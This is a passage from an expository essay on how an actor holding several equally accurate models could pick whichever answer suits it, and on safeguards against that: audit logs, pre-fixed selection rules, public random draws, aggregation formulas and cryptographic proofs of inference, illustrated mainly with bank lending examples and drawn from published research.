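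*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) also found that full disclosure did not always settle whether explanations had been cherry-picked. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed a decision, such as a higher income. In simulations on the Adult data, a provider generated ten explanations per person and avoided any that involved sex, relationship or marital status. If the provider claimed to pick the explanation closest to the person's actual details, an auditor with all the code and random seeds could disprove the claim. If it claimed to pick the explanation with the fewest changes, none of the first ten cases and only eight of the first 100 contradicted it. A provider can therefore look at the explanations first and then announce whichever criterion best hides the selection.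 Hinns and colleagues conclude that fixing the procedure in advance is a better safeguard than trying to detect selection afterwards.

Looking inside the models probably helps less against selection than against falsified answers. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied their access to the model, number of queries and computing power. Access to the model's internal layers was decisive when the auditor had to tell whether a developer had reported the model's real response to a query or its response to a different input. When the auditor had to estimate the gap between the model's average predictions for two groups, more queries and computing power mattered more than access. A selected answer is a real response to the actual query, so the model's internal layers would show nothing unusual.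 Comparing friends with strangers is closer to the group task, which suggests asking for more answers before seeking internal access.

### Comparing the log with the answers

The simplest test uses a log of which model answered each query. For each query on which the models disagree, the auditor checks whether the reported answer was the one the actor would have preferred. In the coin example, if the choice of model had nothing to do with the answers, the preferred answer would come up about half the time. The probability of it coming up on ten such queries in a row by chance is 1 in 1,024. The models disagree on half of all queries, so about 20 queries are enough to expose an actor who always steers.

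The test also needs far fewer queries than the test of outcomes when steering is rare. Suppose the actor normally reports model A but looks for a higher answer on a random 5% of queries. Model B's answer is higher on a quarter of these, so it appears in the log about once in 80 queries. After 800 queries, the log would contain about ten switches to model B, all upward. The test of outcomes needed 33,600 queries. The actor could hide the switches by choosing between the models at random on the other 95% of queries, but the auditor would still reach two standard errors after about 3,200 queries.

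An auditor who has the recorded models doesn't have to trust the log. The auditor can rerun all of them on a query to see which could have produced the reported answer, and when they disagree, often only one matches. The log has to specify every setting that can change an answer, including the calibration curve, since Cavus warns that black-box tests would miss steering done through that curve.

Without a log or copies of the models, an auditor can try to identify a language model from its outputs. Researchers have developed such tests to catch companies that sell access to one model but secretly answer some requests with another, often cheaper, one. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes substitution in a small share of answers as both the hard case and the commercially relevant one. In *KBF* (2026), which tested four pairs of comparable models, one round of testing reached a 95% detection rate only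 when the substitute handled at least 34% to 75% of requests, depending on the pair. A second round lowered that threshold to between 22% and 55%. An actor who switches models on 5% of queries would probably escape detection.

Getting the log may be the main difficulty. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) classes such logs as "grey-box" evidence, which an investigator can examine without access to the model's internals. Typically, a company that runs someone else's model has this evidence, while an outside regulator sees only inputs and outputs and depends on the company for anything more.

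A one-sided log does not prove selection, because a bank might send all recent movers to the model with the most data on them, and that model might give more favorable predictions. The auditor then needs to know whether the bank adopted this rule before it saw the predictions. The auditor also can't detect one-off selection from the log, because the same model appears on every line.

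## Rules that fix in advance which model answers

A selection rule is a procedure, fixed in advance, that specifies which model answers which query. If a bank uses one model for all recent movers, an auditor needs to know whether the bank decided to do so before it saw the predictions. The bank can show that it did by recording its selection rule along with its models.

### What a rule may depend on

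A rule may depend on the query, but not on the models' answers or on the outcome the actor wants. In symbols, a rule r takes the query x and, if it involves chance, a public random number u. It returns the number of the model that has to answer, so the audience receives

g(x) = fₛ(x), where s = r(x, u).

The rule "questions about elections go to model 1 and questions about prices go to model 2" meets the condition. "Use whichever model gives the higher probability" fails it, and so does "use the model that our senior analyst finds most convincing in this case", because the analyst will have seen the answers. A simple test is whether someone who has the rule and the query can work out which model must answer without running any of the models.

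A rule can pass this test and still break the condition if the actor used the models' answers to write it. An actor who has run every model on the likely queries can write a list that assigns each query to a model with a convenient answer, and the list will look like any other rule. The condition therefore applies both when the actor writes the rule and when the actor uses it.

Some honest procedures do use the answers, for example by averaging them. These are aggregation rules, which combine the models instead of choosing one.

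### One named model for everything

The simplest rule is to choose one model and use it for every query. A friend and a stranger with identical details then get the same answer, and an inspector can check any answer by rerunning that model. The actor can select only once, so the choice of model can change at most the share of predictions given by the discrepancy, not the larger share given by the ambiguity.

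The actor still decides which model to name, and may already know of a query that matters. A bank, for example, may expect an application from its chairman's son. If the rule also lets the bank switch to a different model when the named one "fails", the bank can declare a failure whenever it dislikes an answer. The record should therefore name the substitute and define failure by a mechanical test, such as whether the model returns a number within a minute.

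### The best scorer on a fixed dataset

The rule can also specify a test for choosing the model. On a stated date, the bank scores all its recorded models on a stated dataset, and the model with the best score answers every query until the next such date. The Scientist AI design has a similar rule for choosing among checkpoints.

The choice of score can determine which model is selected. Suppose an event happens 20% of the time, and one model always gives it a probability of 10% while another always gives it 30%. Both models have an expected Brier score of 0.17. But the expected log probability of the actual outcome is −0.545 under the first model and −0.526 under the second, so a rule based on likelihood selects the second.

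Whitmeyer (2026), in *How to Pick a Model if You Must*, gives a reason to prefer likelihood. The setting has a true distribution P over a finite set of outcomes, and each model θ gives every outcome z a positive probability Q_θ(z). A selection rule picks one or more models from any such list. Whitmeyer asks three things of it:

- **Consistency when models are removed.** If the rule picks at least one of two models from the full list, then removing all the other models does not change which of the two it picks.
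- **A correct model beats an incorrect one.** If only two models are available and one of them matches the true distribution, the rule picks that one alone.
- **Irrelevant feedback changes nothing.** Suppose that each outcome arrives with an extra report, and that once the outcome is known, all models give the same probability to every report that can actually occur. Adding these reports does not change the choice.

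With a continuity condition added, the only rule that satisfies all three is to pick the models with the highest expected log likelihood,

Σ_z P(z) log Q_θ(z).

In practice, every available model is usually incorrect, and none of the three requirements directly ranks two incorrect models. Together, however, the requirements determine the ranking. Choosing by the Brier score satisfies the first two, so it must violate the third, which concerns irrelevant feedback.

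Consistency is useful against an actor with a committed set, because withdrawing a third model cannot change the choice between the other two. Whitmeyer shows that neither new names nor identical copies affect the selection, so recording a model several times under different names does not help the actor either.

However, the rule can pick more than one model. The bank's salary model and address model have the same likelihood on the table of 100 applicants, so the rule returns both. It therefore cannot choose between models that are equally credible in this strict sense, which is the choice that matters most here. The record has to include a tie-break, such as taking the model with the lowest number on the list or holding a single public draw.

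With a finite dataset, exact ties are rare, but luck can decide between models that perform as similarly as the three language-model forecasters that Tao and colleagues could not separate statistically. This does no harm if nobody could have predicted the winner, because the rule only has to keep the actor's interests out of the choice. But an actor who has already scored the models in several ways can pick the test that its preferred model wins. The bank should therefore choose the scoring method, the dataset and the date before anyone has scored the models, ideally with cases whose outcomes are still unknown.

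### Filling the set to suit the rule

A best-scorer rule restricts only which model is chosen from the set. An actor who also decides which models go into the set can still steer the result, and economists have studied to what extent.

*Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021) describes a persuader who cannot change the data but can offer an audience a model for interpreting them. The audience adopts whichever available model made the data most probable. In the main example, an entrepreneur's first two startups failed and the next three succeeded. An investor who starts by treating all success rates as equally probable, and assumes the rate never changes, would give the next startup a 57% chance of success. The persuader suggests that the rate changed after the second failure, so only the last three startups count, and the estimate rises to 80%. The five results had a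 probability of 1.7% under the constant-rate model and 8.3% under the persuader's model, so the investor adopts the persuader's model, even if the rate was actually constant.

The persuader faces a trade-off because the better a model fits the data, the less it can move beliefs. If a model makes the data unsurprising, the data give people little reason to change their minds. Schwartzstein and Sunderam point out that nobody could use a single successful free throw to show that a player is the next LeBron James. Free throws often succeed, and players like him are extremely rare.

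This persuader sees the data before proposing a model, which is impossible when the set of models is fixed in advance. *Tailored Stories* (Aina, 2024) studies what a persuader can still do after committing to every model before the data, or "signal", arrive. The persuader may commit to several models, and the audience again adopts the one that best fits the signal it sees.

One of Aina's examples is a financial adviser who wants clients to bet on a rising market. The clients think there is a 70% chance that it will rise. Each has seen either good or bad past returns, and the adviser does not know which. The adviser offers two models, one in which past returns always continue and one in which they always reverse. Good past returns have a probability of 70% under the first model and 30% under the second, so a client who has seen good returns adopts the first and becomes certain that the market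 will rise. A client who has seen bad returns adopts the second and becomes equally certain that it will rise.

Aina's theorem gives the limit of this technique. Let μ₀(ω) be the prior probability of a state ω, and μₛ(ω) its probability after the signal s. The maximal movement after that signal is

δ(s) = max over ω of { μₛ(ω) / μ₀(ω) }.

A model that moves beliefs this far can give the signal a probability of at most 1/δ(s). A persuader can produce a given set of beliefs, one for each signal, exactly when the harmonic mean of the movements is no greater than the number of signals. This is equivalent to

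Σₛ 1/δ(s) ≥ 1.

With two signals, this holds because the probabilities a model gives them add up to 1. If the model designed for one signal gives it a probability of 1/δ, it gives the other signal 1 − 1/δ, and the model designed for that other signal must fit it at least as well.

Suppose a supervisor thinks there is a 30% chance that a bank's loan book is sound, and will see either few or many defaults next quarter. The bank registers two models in advance. In model 1, many defaults are a sign of trouble, while in model 2 they are a sign of health because a sound bank clears out its bad loans early.

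| | Few defaults if sound | Few defaults if unsound | Overall chance of few defaults | Belief after few | Belief after many |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model 1 | 100% | 43% | 60% | 50% | 0% |
| Model 2 | 0% | 57% | 40% | 0% | 50% |

If there are few defaults, model 1 fits better (the probability of this outcome is 60% under model 1 and 40% under model 2), and the supervisor's belief that the book is sound rises from 30% to 50%. If there are many, model 2 fits better by the same margin, and the belief again rises to 50%. The belief could not rise in both cases if the supervisor used only one of the models. Under model 1, for example, it would rise to 50% with probability 0.6 and fall to 0% with probability 0.4, which averages to the original 30%.

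The theorem requires 0.3/q₁ + 0.3/q₂ ≥ 1 for beliefs q₁ and q₂ that are both above 30%. The bank could therefore raise the belief to 60% after both signals, if ties are broken in its favor. If it raised the belief to 70% after few defaults, it could raise it to at most 52.5% after many.

More signals give the persuader more freedom. Every combination of beliefs is possible when the prior probability of the least likely state is at least one divided by the number of signals. With four possible default figures instead of two, the bank could convince this supervisor of anything. But it might need a separate model for each figure, so limiting the number of recorded models restricts the bank.

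Committing in advance costs the persuader something only with some audiences. With clients who start at 70%, the adviser loses nothing. With clients who start at 30%, the most profitable pair of models produces beliefs of 43% after good returns and 100% after bad ones. The adviser expects 45% of clients to have seen good returns, so the average investment is 0.45 × 43% + 0.55 × 100% ≈ 74% of the maximum. Commitment thus costs about 26% of the possible commission. (The paper gives the cost as 74%, which is the share the adviser keeps.)

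The theory assumes a naive audience that considers only the models it is offered and uses the same signal both to choose a model and to update its beliefs. A supervisor who gave the bank's two models equal weight and averaged over them would stay at 30% whatever happened. A best-scorer rule can also avoid using the data twice by testing the models on one group of cases and applying the winner to others. Letting outsiders add models is a weaker safeguard, because in the entrepreneur example the true model was available but lost, partly because the persuader had seen the data. Nobody who supplies models should therefore have seen the test cases.

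### Routing by declared features

One model may be better at predicting elections and another at predicting prices, which is a good reason to choose the model by the subject of the query. The record then lists the relevant features of a query and the model assigned to each. Anyone can apply such a rule without seeing an answer, but its author may have chosen the features with the answers in mind.

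Suppose that the bank sends recent movers to its salary model, "because a new address tells us little", and everyone else to its address model, "because a long stay tells us a lot". Both reasons sound sensible. The results are:

| Applicant | Salary model | Address model | Model that answers | Reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steady salary, long at one address | 90% | 90% | Address | 90% |
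| Steady salary, recently moved | 90% | 50% | Salary | 90% |
| No steady salary, long at one address | 50% | 90% | Address | 90% |
| No steady salary, recently moved | 50% | 50% | Salary | 50% |

Every applicant gets the higher of the two probabilities. The opposite routing sends recent movers to the address model and everyone else to the salary model, so every applicant gets the lower one. A bank that knows both models can therefore choose either outcome and still have a respectable explanation.

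Routing prevents the bank from favouring a friend over a stranger with the same details, because both go to the same model. The remaining bias is the same for everyone and is visible in the composite predictor's record on past applicants. The bank should publish that record instead of the two models' scores. It could also have someone who has not seen the models' answers write the routing rule.

Categories need clear boundaries. A question about whether a central bank governor will resign could count as politics or economics, and an actor who picks the category after seeing both models' answers is again choosing by result. To prevent this, the record can state which category takes precedence or name a program that sorts queries by their text. The categories should also be broad, because a rule with enough features can pick out a single applicant by postcode, age and employer without naming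 them.

### A random draw from a public seed

A draw removes the actor's control over which recorded model answers a query. It could work like this:

1. The bank publishes a numbered list of its models.
2. It registers the exact text of a query.
3. A source that the bank cannot influence then produces a random number, the seed. The next result of a national lottery would do.
4. A public formula turns the text and the seed into a number on the list, and that model answers.

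Anyone can repeat the last step and check the result. The seed has to become known only after the text is registered. Otherwise the bank can work out which model each possible wording would draw and register a wording that draws a convenient model, leaving no trace of the wordings it rejected.

Even in the right order, an actor who dislikes an answer can register the question again in slightly different words and get a new draw. If a share a of the models gives the wanted answer, the chance of getting it at least once in n independent draws is 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ:

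| Share of models with the wanted answer | 1 draw | 3 draws | 10 draws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 40% |
| 20% | 20% | 49% | 89% |
| 50% | 50% | 88% | 99.9% |

If a fifth of the models give the wanted answer, ten random draws will produce it at least once with a probability of 0.89. An actor willing to draw ten times is therefore nearly as free to choose the answer as one with no rule.

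One remedy is canonical wording, in which a template turns every version of a question into the same text, so that the same model is selected each time. The template should also treat a question and its negation as one question, since otherwise two models might answer them and contradict each other. For decisions about people, the formula that selects the model can use a case number instead of the text, so that rewording has no effect.

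The other remedy is to allow one draw per question. Registering the same question again returns the first answer, and the bank must log every registered question, including any it later withdraws. Somebody still has to decide when two questions are the same. "Will this applicant repay within 12 months?" and "Will this applicant repay within 13 months?" are different questions, but a bank that may ask both gets two draws. A simple solution is to treat all questions about one loan application as one question.

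Near-copies of a model also skew a draw. If the bank records nine slightly different versions of the salary model and one address model, the draw has a 90% chance of picking the salary model's answer. The draw should therefore choose a group of similar models first, then a model within that group.

### Does one fixed model wrong the same people every time?

If a lender always uses the same model and that model wrongly rejects someone, the lender will reject that person again and again. Several philosophers and computer scientists consider this a reason to prefer choosing the model at random.

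Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that a single arbitrary rejection does not wrong the applicant. They see a moral problem when many employers or lenders use the same model, because it then shuts the same person out of a range of opportunities. In their example, ten of 1,000 job applicants are qualified. One model accepts nine of them and rejects Juan, while an equally good model accepts Juan and rejects Alice. They propose keeping a group of equally good models and drawing one at random for each decision. If ten employers all used the first model, every one of them would reject Juan. If each employer instead drew independently between the two models, the chance that all ten would reject him would be 1 in 1,024.

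Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, build on the philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness. In this theory, a person has a claim to a good if fairness requires considering them for it, for example because of need or merit. When there is not enough for everyone, each claimant should get a chance that grows with the strength of their claim. Always giving the good to the strongest claimant would leave someone with a slightly weaker claim no chance of getting it. Jain, Creel and Wilson add that models only estimate the strength of claims, so a rule without randomness always follows those estimates, even when they are wrong.

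There is evidence that models reject the same people repeatedly. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied about four million job applications to 156 employers, all screened by models from the company pymetrics. Of the people who applied for ten positions, the models rejected 4% for all ten, more than chance would predict, partly because 42 models each served more than one employer. In a simulation, applicants had to apply for 25 positions to bring their risk of being rejected for all of them below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent. These models screened for different jobs, so the study does not show how much a draw among equally good models for one job would help.

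In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), philosopher Brian Hedden and computer scientist Manish Raghavan reject most of the argument. They point out that the number of jobs does not depend on how many algorithms employers use, so the same number of people end up without a job. A candidate rejected by one employer may also be the next employer's first choice, because the person ranked above them is no longer available. They note that Broome gives no real argument for weighted lotteries when claims are unequal, and that fairness might require giving the job to the person with the strongest claim. A single algorithm also makes discrimination easier to find and remove, because outcomes depend directly on its ranking.

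The point about a fixed number of jobs applies less to loans. A lender that approves everyone above a cut-off does not have a fixed number of loans to give, so a different model at another lender may get someone a loan without taking it from anyone else. The argument for lotteries does not apply to forecasts of elections or prices, because nobody has a claim to a favourable answer.

A draw also helps only people about whom the models disagree, and Singh and Castillo's models for the Catalan prisons mostly made the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models also tend to make the same mistakes. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Allocation Multiplicity*, warn that all equally good models may rate some qualified people as risky, because the available features and training data are biased against those people. In a small example, ten people,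 six of them qualified, compete for five places. There are 60 ways to choose four qualified people and one unqualified person, but two equally accurate models find only two of them, so drawing between those models would ignore the other 58.

As a compromise, each lender can draw one model at random and use it for every applicant. An applicant whom one lender's model misjudges can then try another lender, but no lender can redraw after seeing an answer. A separate draw for each decision makes more sense when a single institution controls the good, such as places in a public programme, because applicants have nowhere else to go.

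### Making the rule binding

A rule does little to constrain an actor who can rewrite it later. For a one-off analysis, such as an expert report in a lawsuit, Chou and colleagues recommend pre-registration, in which the analyst files the search plan before starting. US regulators already require this for the statistical analysis of drug trials. Pre-registration takes little effort in these cases because there is only one analysis to plan.

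They consider pre-registration less suitable for models in daily use, since firms keep updating them and may change what the models are meant to predict. They recommend instead that firms keep dated versions, so that a disputed decision is reviewed using the model that made it. The firm then cannot train a more convenient model after a complaint. They also suggest committing to public, general-purpose models, which leave the user fewer settings to adjust.

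Dating each version stops a firm from replacing it later, but the firm can still select among versions. If it runs several dated versions at once, it can pick a different one for each query unless a rule specifies which applies. If it decides when to update, it can bring an update forward or delay it to suit a particular case. The record should therefore include the update dates along with the model files, random seeds, calibration curves, tie-breaks and wording rules. The register must also be public enough for others to see how many plans each actor has filed. Otherwise a bank could file five sealed plans and later reveal only the one that gave the answers it wanted.

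Cryptography can reduce the need to trust the actor's records. In the system described in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025), a model's owner publishes a commitment, a short code computed from the model's parameters that in practice fits no other model. With every answer, the owner sends a proof that the committed model produced it. The user can check the proof against the published code without learning anything about the parameters. Wang built a version of this system for DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion parameters.

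The proofs are slow to produce. *NanoZK* (Zhaohui Wang, 2026) splits the work into separate proofs for each layer of the network, so that several processors can share it. For GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, proving one pass is still projected to take about 14 minutes on one graphics processor and two minutes on 12. This could be acceptable for a medical or legal decision but not for a conversation. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), none of the four vendors it examined offers such proofs, and for the largest models the cost is orders of magnitude too high for commercial use.

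Even a perfect proof shows only that a particular committed model gave this answer to this query, not that it was the right model to use. The bank with two models could send its friend a valid proof that the salary model gave 90%, and the stranger a valid proof that the address model gave 50%.

A public selection rule closes this gap with little extra work. The stranger can apply the rule to the query to find out which model should have answered, then check that the proof refers to that model's commitment. If the rule assigns both applicants to the salary model, the proof from the address model shows that the bank broke the rule. This check works only if the stranger knows the exact query the bank registered, including its description of the application.

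## Combining the models' answers

With an aggregation rule A, every recorded model counts on every query:

g(x) = A(f₁(x), …, f_K(x)).

The actor then has no model to choose, and an auditor can check any reported answer by rerunning the whole set and applying A.

The actor still chooses A, and that choice can decide a case. The bank that lends at 75% and above has one model that gives 90% to an applicant with a steady salary and a recent move, and another that gives 50%. The usual rules would treat this applicant as follows:

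| Rule | Combined answer | Loan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic average | 70% | No |
| Geometric average | 75% | Yes |
| Multiplication of odds | 79% | Yes |
| Bayesian model averaging | 70% | No |
| Majority vote | One vote each | Depends on the tie-break |
| Worst case | 50% | No |
| Abstention when models disagree | None | Depends on who decides |

If a bank could pick the rule for combining the two models' answers after seeing them, it would be as free to choose the outcome as it was without a rule. The bank therefore has to record the formula, the weights and the tie-breaking rules along with the models.

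### Averaging probabilities

The arithmetic average, or linear pool, gives each model a non-negative weight, and the weights add up to 1:

p = w₁p₁ + … + w_K p_K.

In the example with two coins, where each model is given the result of only one coin, an equal-weight average gives 70% when both show heads, 50% when they differ and 30% when both show tails. The Brier score falls from 0.21 to 0.19 because the squared error of an equal-weight average is the models' mean squared error minus the variance of their answers. When the coins differ, the answers are 70% and 30%, each 20 points from their mean, so the variance is 0.04. The coins differ half the time and the variance is otherwise zero, so the Brier score falls by 0.02.

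An equal-weight average can therefore never score worse than its models do on average, though it can score worse than the best of them. Averaging helps most when the models disagree. In Spiro's test, the forecasts of GPT-4o and Gemini had a mean squared difference of 0.084. Averaging them would have improved the score by a quarter of that, from 0.18 to about 0.16. *Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989), a review of the research, concluded that combining forecasts can improve accuracy substantially and that simple methods often do reasonably well against complex ones.

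The average can still be miscalibrated. When both coins show heads, both models give 70% and so does their average, but the event happens 90% of the time. Each model has half of the evidence, and averaging doesn't add the halves together. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, describe the same problem with a panel of climate experts. If each expert arrives at 90% from separate private evidence, the panel as a whole has grounds for a higher figure. They recommend multiplying in such cases. For a yes/no question with a shared starting probability, the formula is

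combined odds = (odds₁ × … × odds_K) ÷ (starting odds)^(K−1).

When both coins show heads and the starting probability is 50%, this gives (7/3)² ≈ 5.4 to 1, or 84%. The Brier score falls to 0.172, close to the 0.17 that a model that sees both coins would get. For the bank's applicant, the models' odds are 9 to 1 and 1 to 1, and the starting odds come from the overall repayment rate of 70%. The combined estimate is 79%, and 80% of such applicants repaid.

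The geometric average also multiplies the models' probabilities, but it first raises each one to the power of its model's weight, and it then rescales the products to add up to 1. For a yes/no question, this equals the geometric average of the odds. With equal weights, odds of 9 to 1 and 1 to 1 become 3 to 1, or 75%.

Dietrich and List defend the geometric average for opinions based on the same information, and multiplication for opinions based on separate information. Networks that differ only in their random seeds should be combined with the geometric average, since multiplying their odds would count the same data repeatedly. The salary and address models are closer to having separate information, which favors multiplication. Most real sets of models share some of their information, and Dietrich and List warn that neither rule is right in that case. They think the arithmetic average is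 justified only as a fair procedure, not as a way of finding the truth. Evans and Guo (2022), in *Combining Evidence*, rate it higher because it preserves a consensus about the evidence where other rules do not.

The arithmetic average is also harder to manipulate. The combined probability of an event depends only on the probabilities the models assign to that event, so nobody can change the result for snow by adding hail to the list of questions. When there are more than two possible outcomes, arithmetic averages are the only rules that have this property and also always return the models' shared probabilities when they all agree.

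With the geometric average, the combined probability of one outcome can depend on whether the other outcomes are merged. Suppose one model gives a borrower a 50% chance of paying on time, 40% of paying late and 10% of defaulting, and another gives 50%, 10% and 40%. If the only outcomes are paying on time and not paying on time, both models give 50% for paying on time, and the combined probability is also 50%. With all three outcomes, the geometric averages are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2, and rescaling them to sum to 1 raises the probability of paying on time to 56%. *A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox* discusses a similar case with three experts and attributes the discrepancy to merging the outcomes rather than to the averaging. Either way, a bank that uses this rule has to record the list of outcomes as well.

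### Weights that follow the evidence

Bayesian model averaging weights each model k by its posterior probability given the data D:

p = Σ P(k | D) × p_k.

After ten loans, the model that gave every applicant 80% had a posterior probability of 71%, and the model that gave everyone 60% had 29%, so their weighted average is 74%. After 100 loans, the average is almost the same as the first model's 80%. With enough data, posterior-weighted averaging therefore usually gives almost the same answer as choosing the best-scoring model.

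The method doesn't help with the salary and address models, because their weights stay wherever the bank first put them. Equal weights give the contested applicant 70%, but anyone who could set the initial weights after seeing the models' answers could produce any figure from 50% to 90%. The method also assumes that only one model is correct, while each of these two is partly right.

With fixed weights, the order of operations also matters. Suppose the bank learns that the applicant has a good landlord's reference, which 80% of people who repay and 60% of people who default also have.

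- If each model takes in the reference first, 90% becomes 92.3% and 50% becomes 57.1%. The average is 74.7%, and the bank refuses.
- If the bank averages first, it gets 70%, which the reference raises to 75.7%, and the bank lends.

In *Imaging all the People*, Leitgeb cites a survey, *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986), for the general result that averaging before updating gives a different answer from updating before averaging, except in trivial cases. In the bank's case, the answers differ because the reference is also evidence about the models. The salary model gave the reference a probability of 78% and the address model gave it 70%, so updating after averaging shifts some weight to the salary model. Updating first and then averaging with fixed weights leaves out this shift. If the bank instead averaged the updated predictions with weights of 53% and 47%, both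 orders would give 75.7%.

Dietrich and List point out that someone who controls when a piece of information comes out could exploit this. The geometric average prevents that, since it gives the applicant 80% in either order. Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986), in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, work out all the formulas for which the order makes no difference. Leitgeb would rather keep the arithmetic average and its weights and replace the usual method of updating. But the replacement suits news that the world has changed, and a landlord's reference only adds information about existing facts. A bank would find it simpler to put the order on record, for example by specifying that every model gets the complete file before averaging.

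### Majority votes and contradictions

The simplest rule for yes/no predictions is to report what more than half of the models predict. In the four-classifier example, only one classifier is wrong about each person, so a vote among the four is right about all 100. This works only if the classifiers are wrong about different people. A vote among Singh and Castillo's models, which mostly made the same mistakes, would repeat those mistakes.

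Votes on related questions can also contradict each other. Suppose that a loan is safe only if the borrower keeps their job and the house keeps its value, and that three models answer as follows:

| | Keeps job | House keeps value | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Model 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each model is consistent, but most of them accept each condition and most reject the claim that both hold. Whoever sets up the vote can therefore get the loan approved by having the models vote on the two conditions separately and drawing the conclusion from the results, or get it refused by having them vote on the conclusion itself.

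List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, show that the problem extends beyond majority voting. They consider rules that accept any combination of consistent views and treat all voters alike and all propositions alike. No such rule always gives a consistent set of answers that covers every question and includes everything that follows from it.

The group can avoid contradictions by naming certain questions as basic, voting only on those and deriving the rest. List and Pettit note that people often disagree about which questions are basic, but a bank can list them before any application arrives. The group can also require a larger majority. With k questions, a threshold of more than (k − 1)/k of the votes rules out contradictions. The table has three questions, so each answer needs more than two thirds of the votes. None of the majorities is that large, so the bank gets no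 answer to any of the questions.

Majority voting creates no conflict if an odd number of models can be arranged in a line so that, on every question, all the models answering yes are on one side and all those answering no are on the other. The majority answer then always matches the middle model's answer. Models that differ only in how optimistic they are would line up this way.

Averaging the models' probabilities avoids the contradiction. If a yes counts as 100% and a no as 0%, the averages in the table are 67%, 67% and 33%, which are consistent with each other. But reading every average above 50% as a yes brings the contradiction back.

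### Copies of the same model

Whoever fills the set can shift an average by including one model several times. Four models at 30% and one at 70% average 38%. Adding five more copies of the last model raises the average to 54% and changes a majority vote from four to one against to six to four in favour. Combining the answers by multiplication is far more sensitive to copies. With a starting probability of 50%, the same five copies move the combined answer from 7% to 84%.

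The actor has to add the copies before the queries are known, so it can't use them to target a single applicant. But it can shift the whole predictor's answers by copying the model that usually gives applicants the most favorable ones.

As with a random draw, one remedy is to group similar models, here by averaging within each family and then across families. If the six copies form one family and the other four models are separate, the answer goes back to 38%. But someone can object that the other four are also a family because they all learned from the same data, which makes the answer 50%. The record must therefore define a family, for example by shared training data or a shared base model, in a way that someone other than the actor can apply.

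Another remedy is to base the weights on how independent the models' errors have been. Suppose three models have equally large errors with no bias, the errors of the first two have a correlation of ρ, and the third model's errors are independent of both. The average has the smallest expected squared error with these weights:

- 1/(3 + ρ) for each of the first two models
- (1 + ρ)/(3 + ρ) for the third

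At ρ = 0, each model gets a third of the weight. At ρ = 1, the first two are in effect copies and share half the weight. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* develops a more general model of this kind for whole probability distributions. The approach needs enough past outcomes to estimate the correlations. It could also take weight away from two very good models if it simply penalised similar answers, because models that are both close to the truth resemble each other.

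### The worst case over plausible models

A worst-case rule takes the most alarming answer that any plausible model gives, so adding copies of a model doesn't change the result. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose using this rule as a guardrail that blocks an AI system's action if the risk of harm is too high. They picture a committee whose members hold different theories, all equally compatible with the data. One member is right, but no one knows which. The committee's highest estimate of the risk therefore can't be lower than the true risk, though the average estimate can be.

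In practice, some theories are more plausible than others, and the rule has to leave out the far-fetched ones. It ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a share α of the running total, meaning its own posterior plus those of all the theories ranked above it. An invented case with four theories:

| Theory | Posterior | Share of running total | Risk of harm |
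| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60% | 100% | 1% |
| 2 | 30% | 33% | 2% |
| 3 | 8% | 8% | 40% |
| 4 | 2% | 2% | 90% |

When α is 10%, the rule keeps the first two theories and gives a risk of 2%. That figure rises to 40% when α is 5% and to 90% when α is 1%. The posterior average is about 6%.

If α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the reported risk is never below the true risk, for any query at any time. This guarantee holds even if the data change over time or depend on the system's own actions, but it requires a very small α. If the true theory had a prior of 10% and the bank wanted 95% confidence, α would have to be below 0.5%. The rule would then keep all four theories and report a risk of 90%.

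For independent data from an unchanging source, Bengio and colleagues have a simpler rule. It takes the risk estimate from the theory with the highest product of posterior and risk, which here is theory 3, at 40%. The rule's estimate is eventually at least as high as the true risk, but the proof doesn't establish how much data that takes.

They used a simulation to measure how much reward is lost to caution. An agent chose repeatedly among ten actions with unknown average rewards, for up to 25 steps, and any reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the run. The guardrail blocked every action whose estimated risk exceeded a cut-off. Over 10,000 runs, a guardrail with a very small α blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely blocked anything, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as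 well as a guardrail that used the posterior average, sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse. Even a guardrail that knew the true risks allowed many explosions when the cut-off was 10%, because a 10% risk at each of 25 steps gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

The guarantee also holds only if the true theory is in the set. The bank's two models both predict a 50% chance of repayment for applicants with no steady salary and a recent move, so the worst case is 50%, but only 20% of these applicants repaid.

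The rule has another drawback for a committed set, which is that a single pessimistic model can determine the answer to every query. In the four-classifier example, a rule that treats a no as the worst case refuses all 100 people and is correct for half of them. An actor who always wants a no could adopt this rule and present it as prudence.

### Abstaining when the models disagree

The rule can also withhold an answer unless the models largely agree. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) gives an early version with a guarantee. It works like this:

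1. Train n models that differ only in random choices, such as the seed.
2. For each query, count the votes for the two most common answers.
3. Calculate how often fair coin tosses would produce a split at least as uneven.
4. If this happens at most 5% of the time, report the majority's answer. Otherwise abstain.

For any query, the ensemble then has at most a 5% chance of reporting a different answer from the one most such models would give. The majority answer can still be wrong, since the guarantee concerns only consistency.

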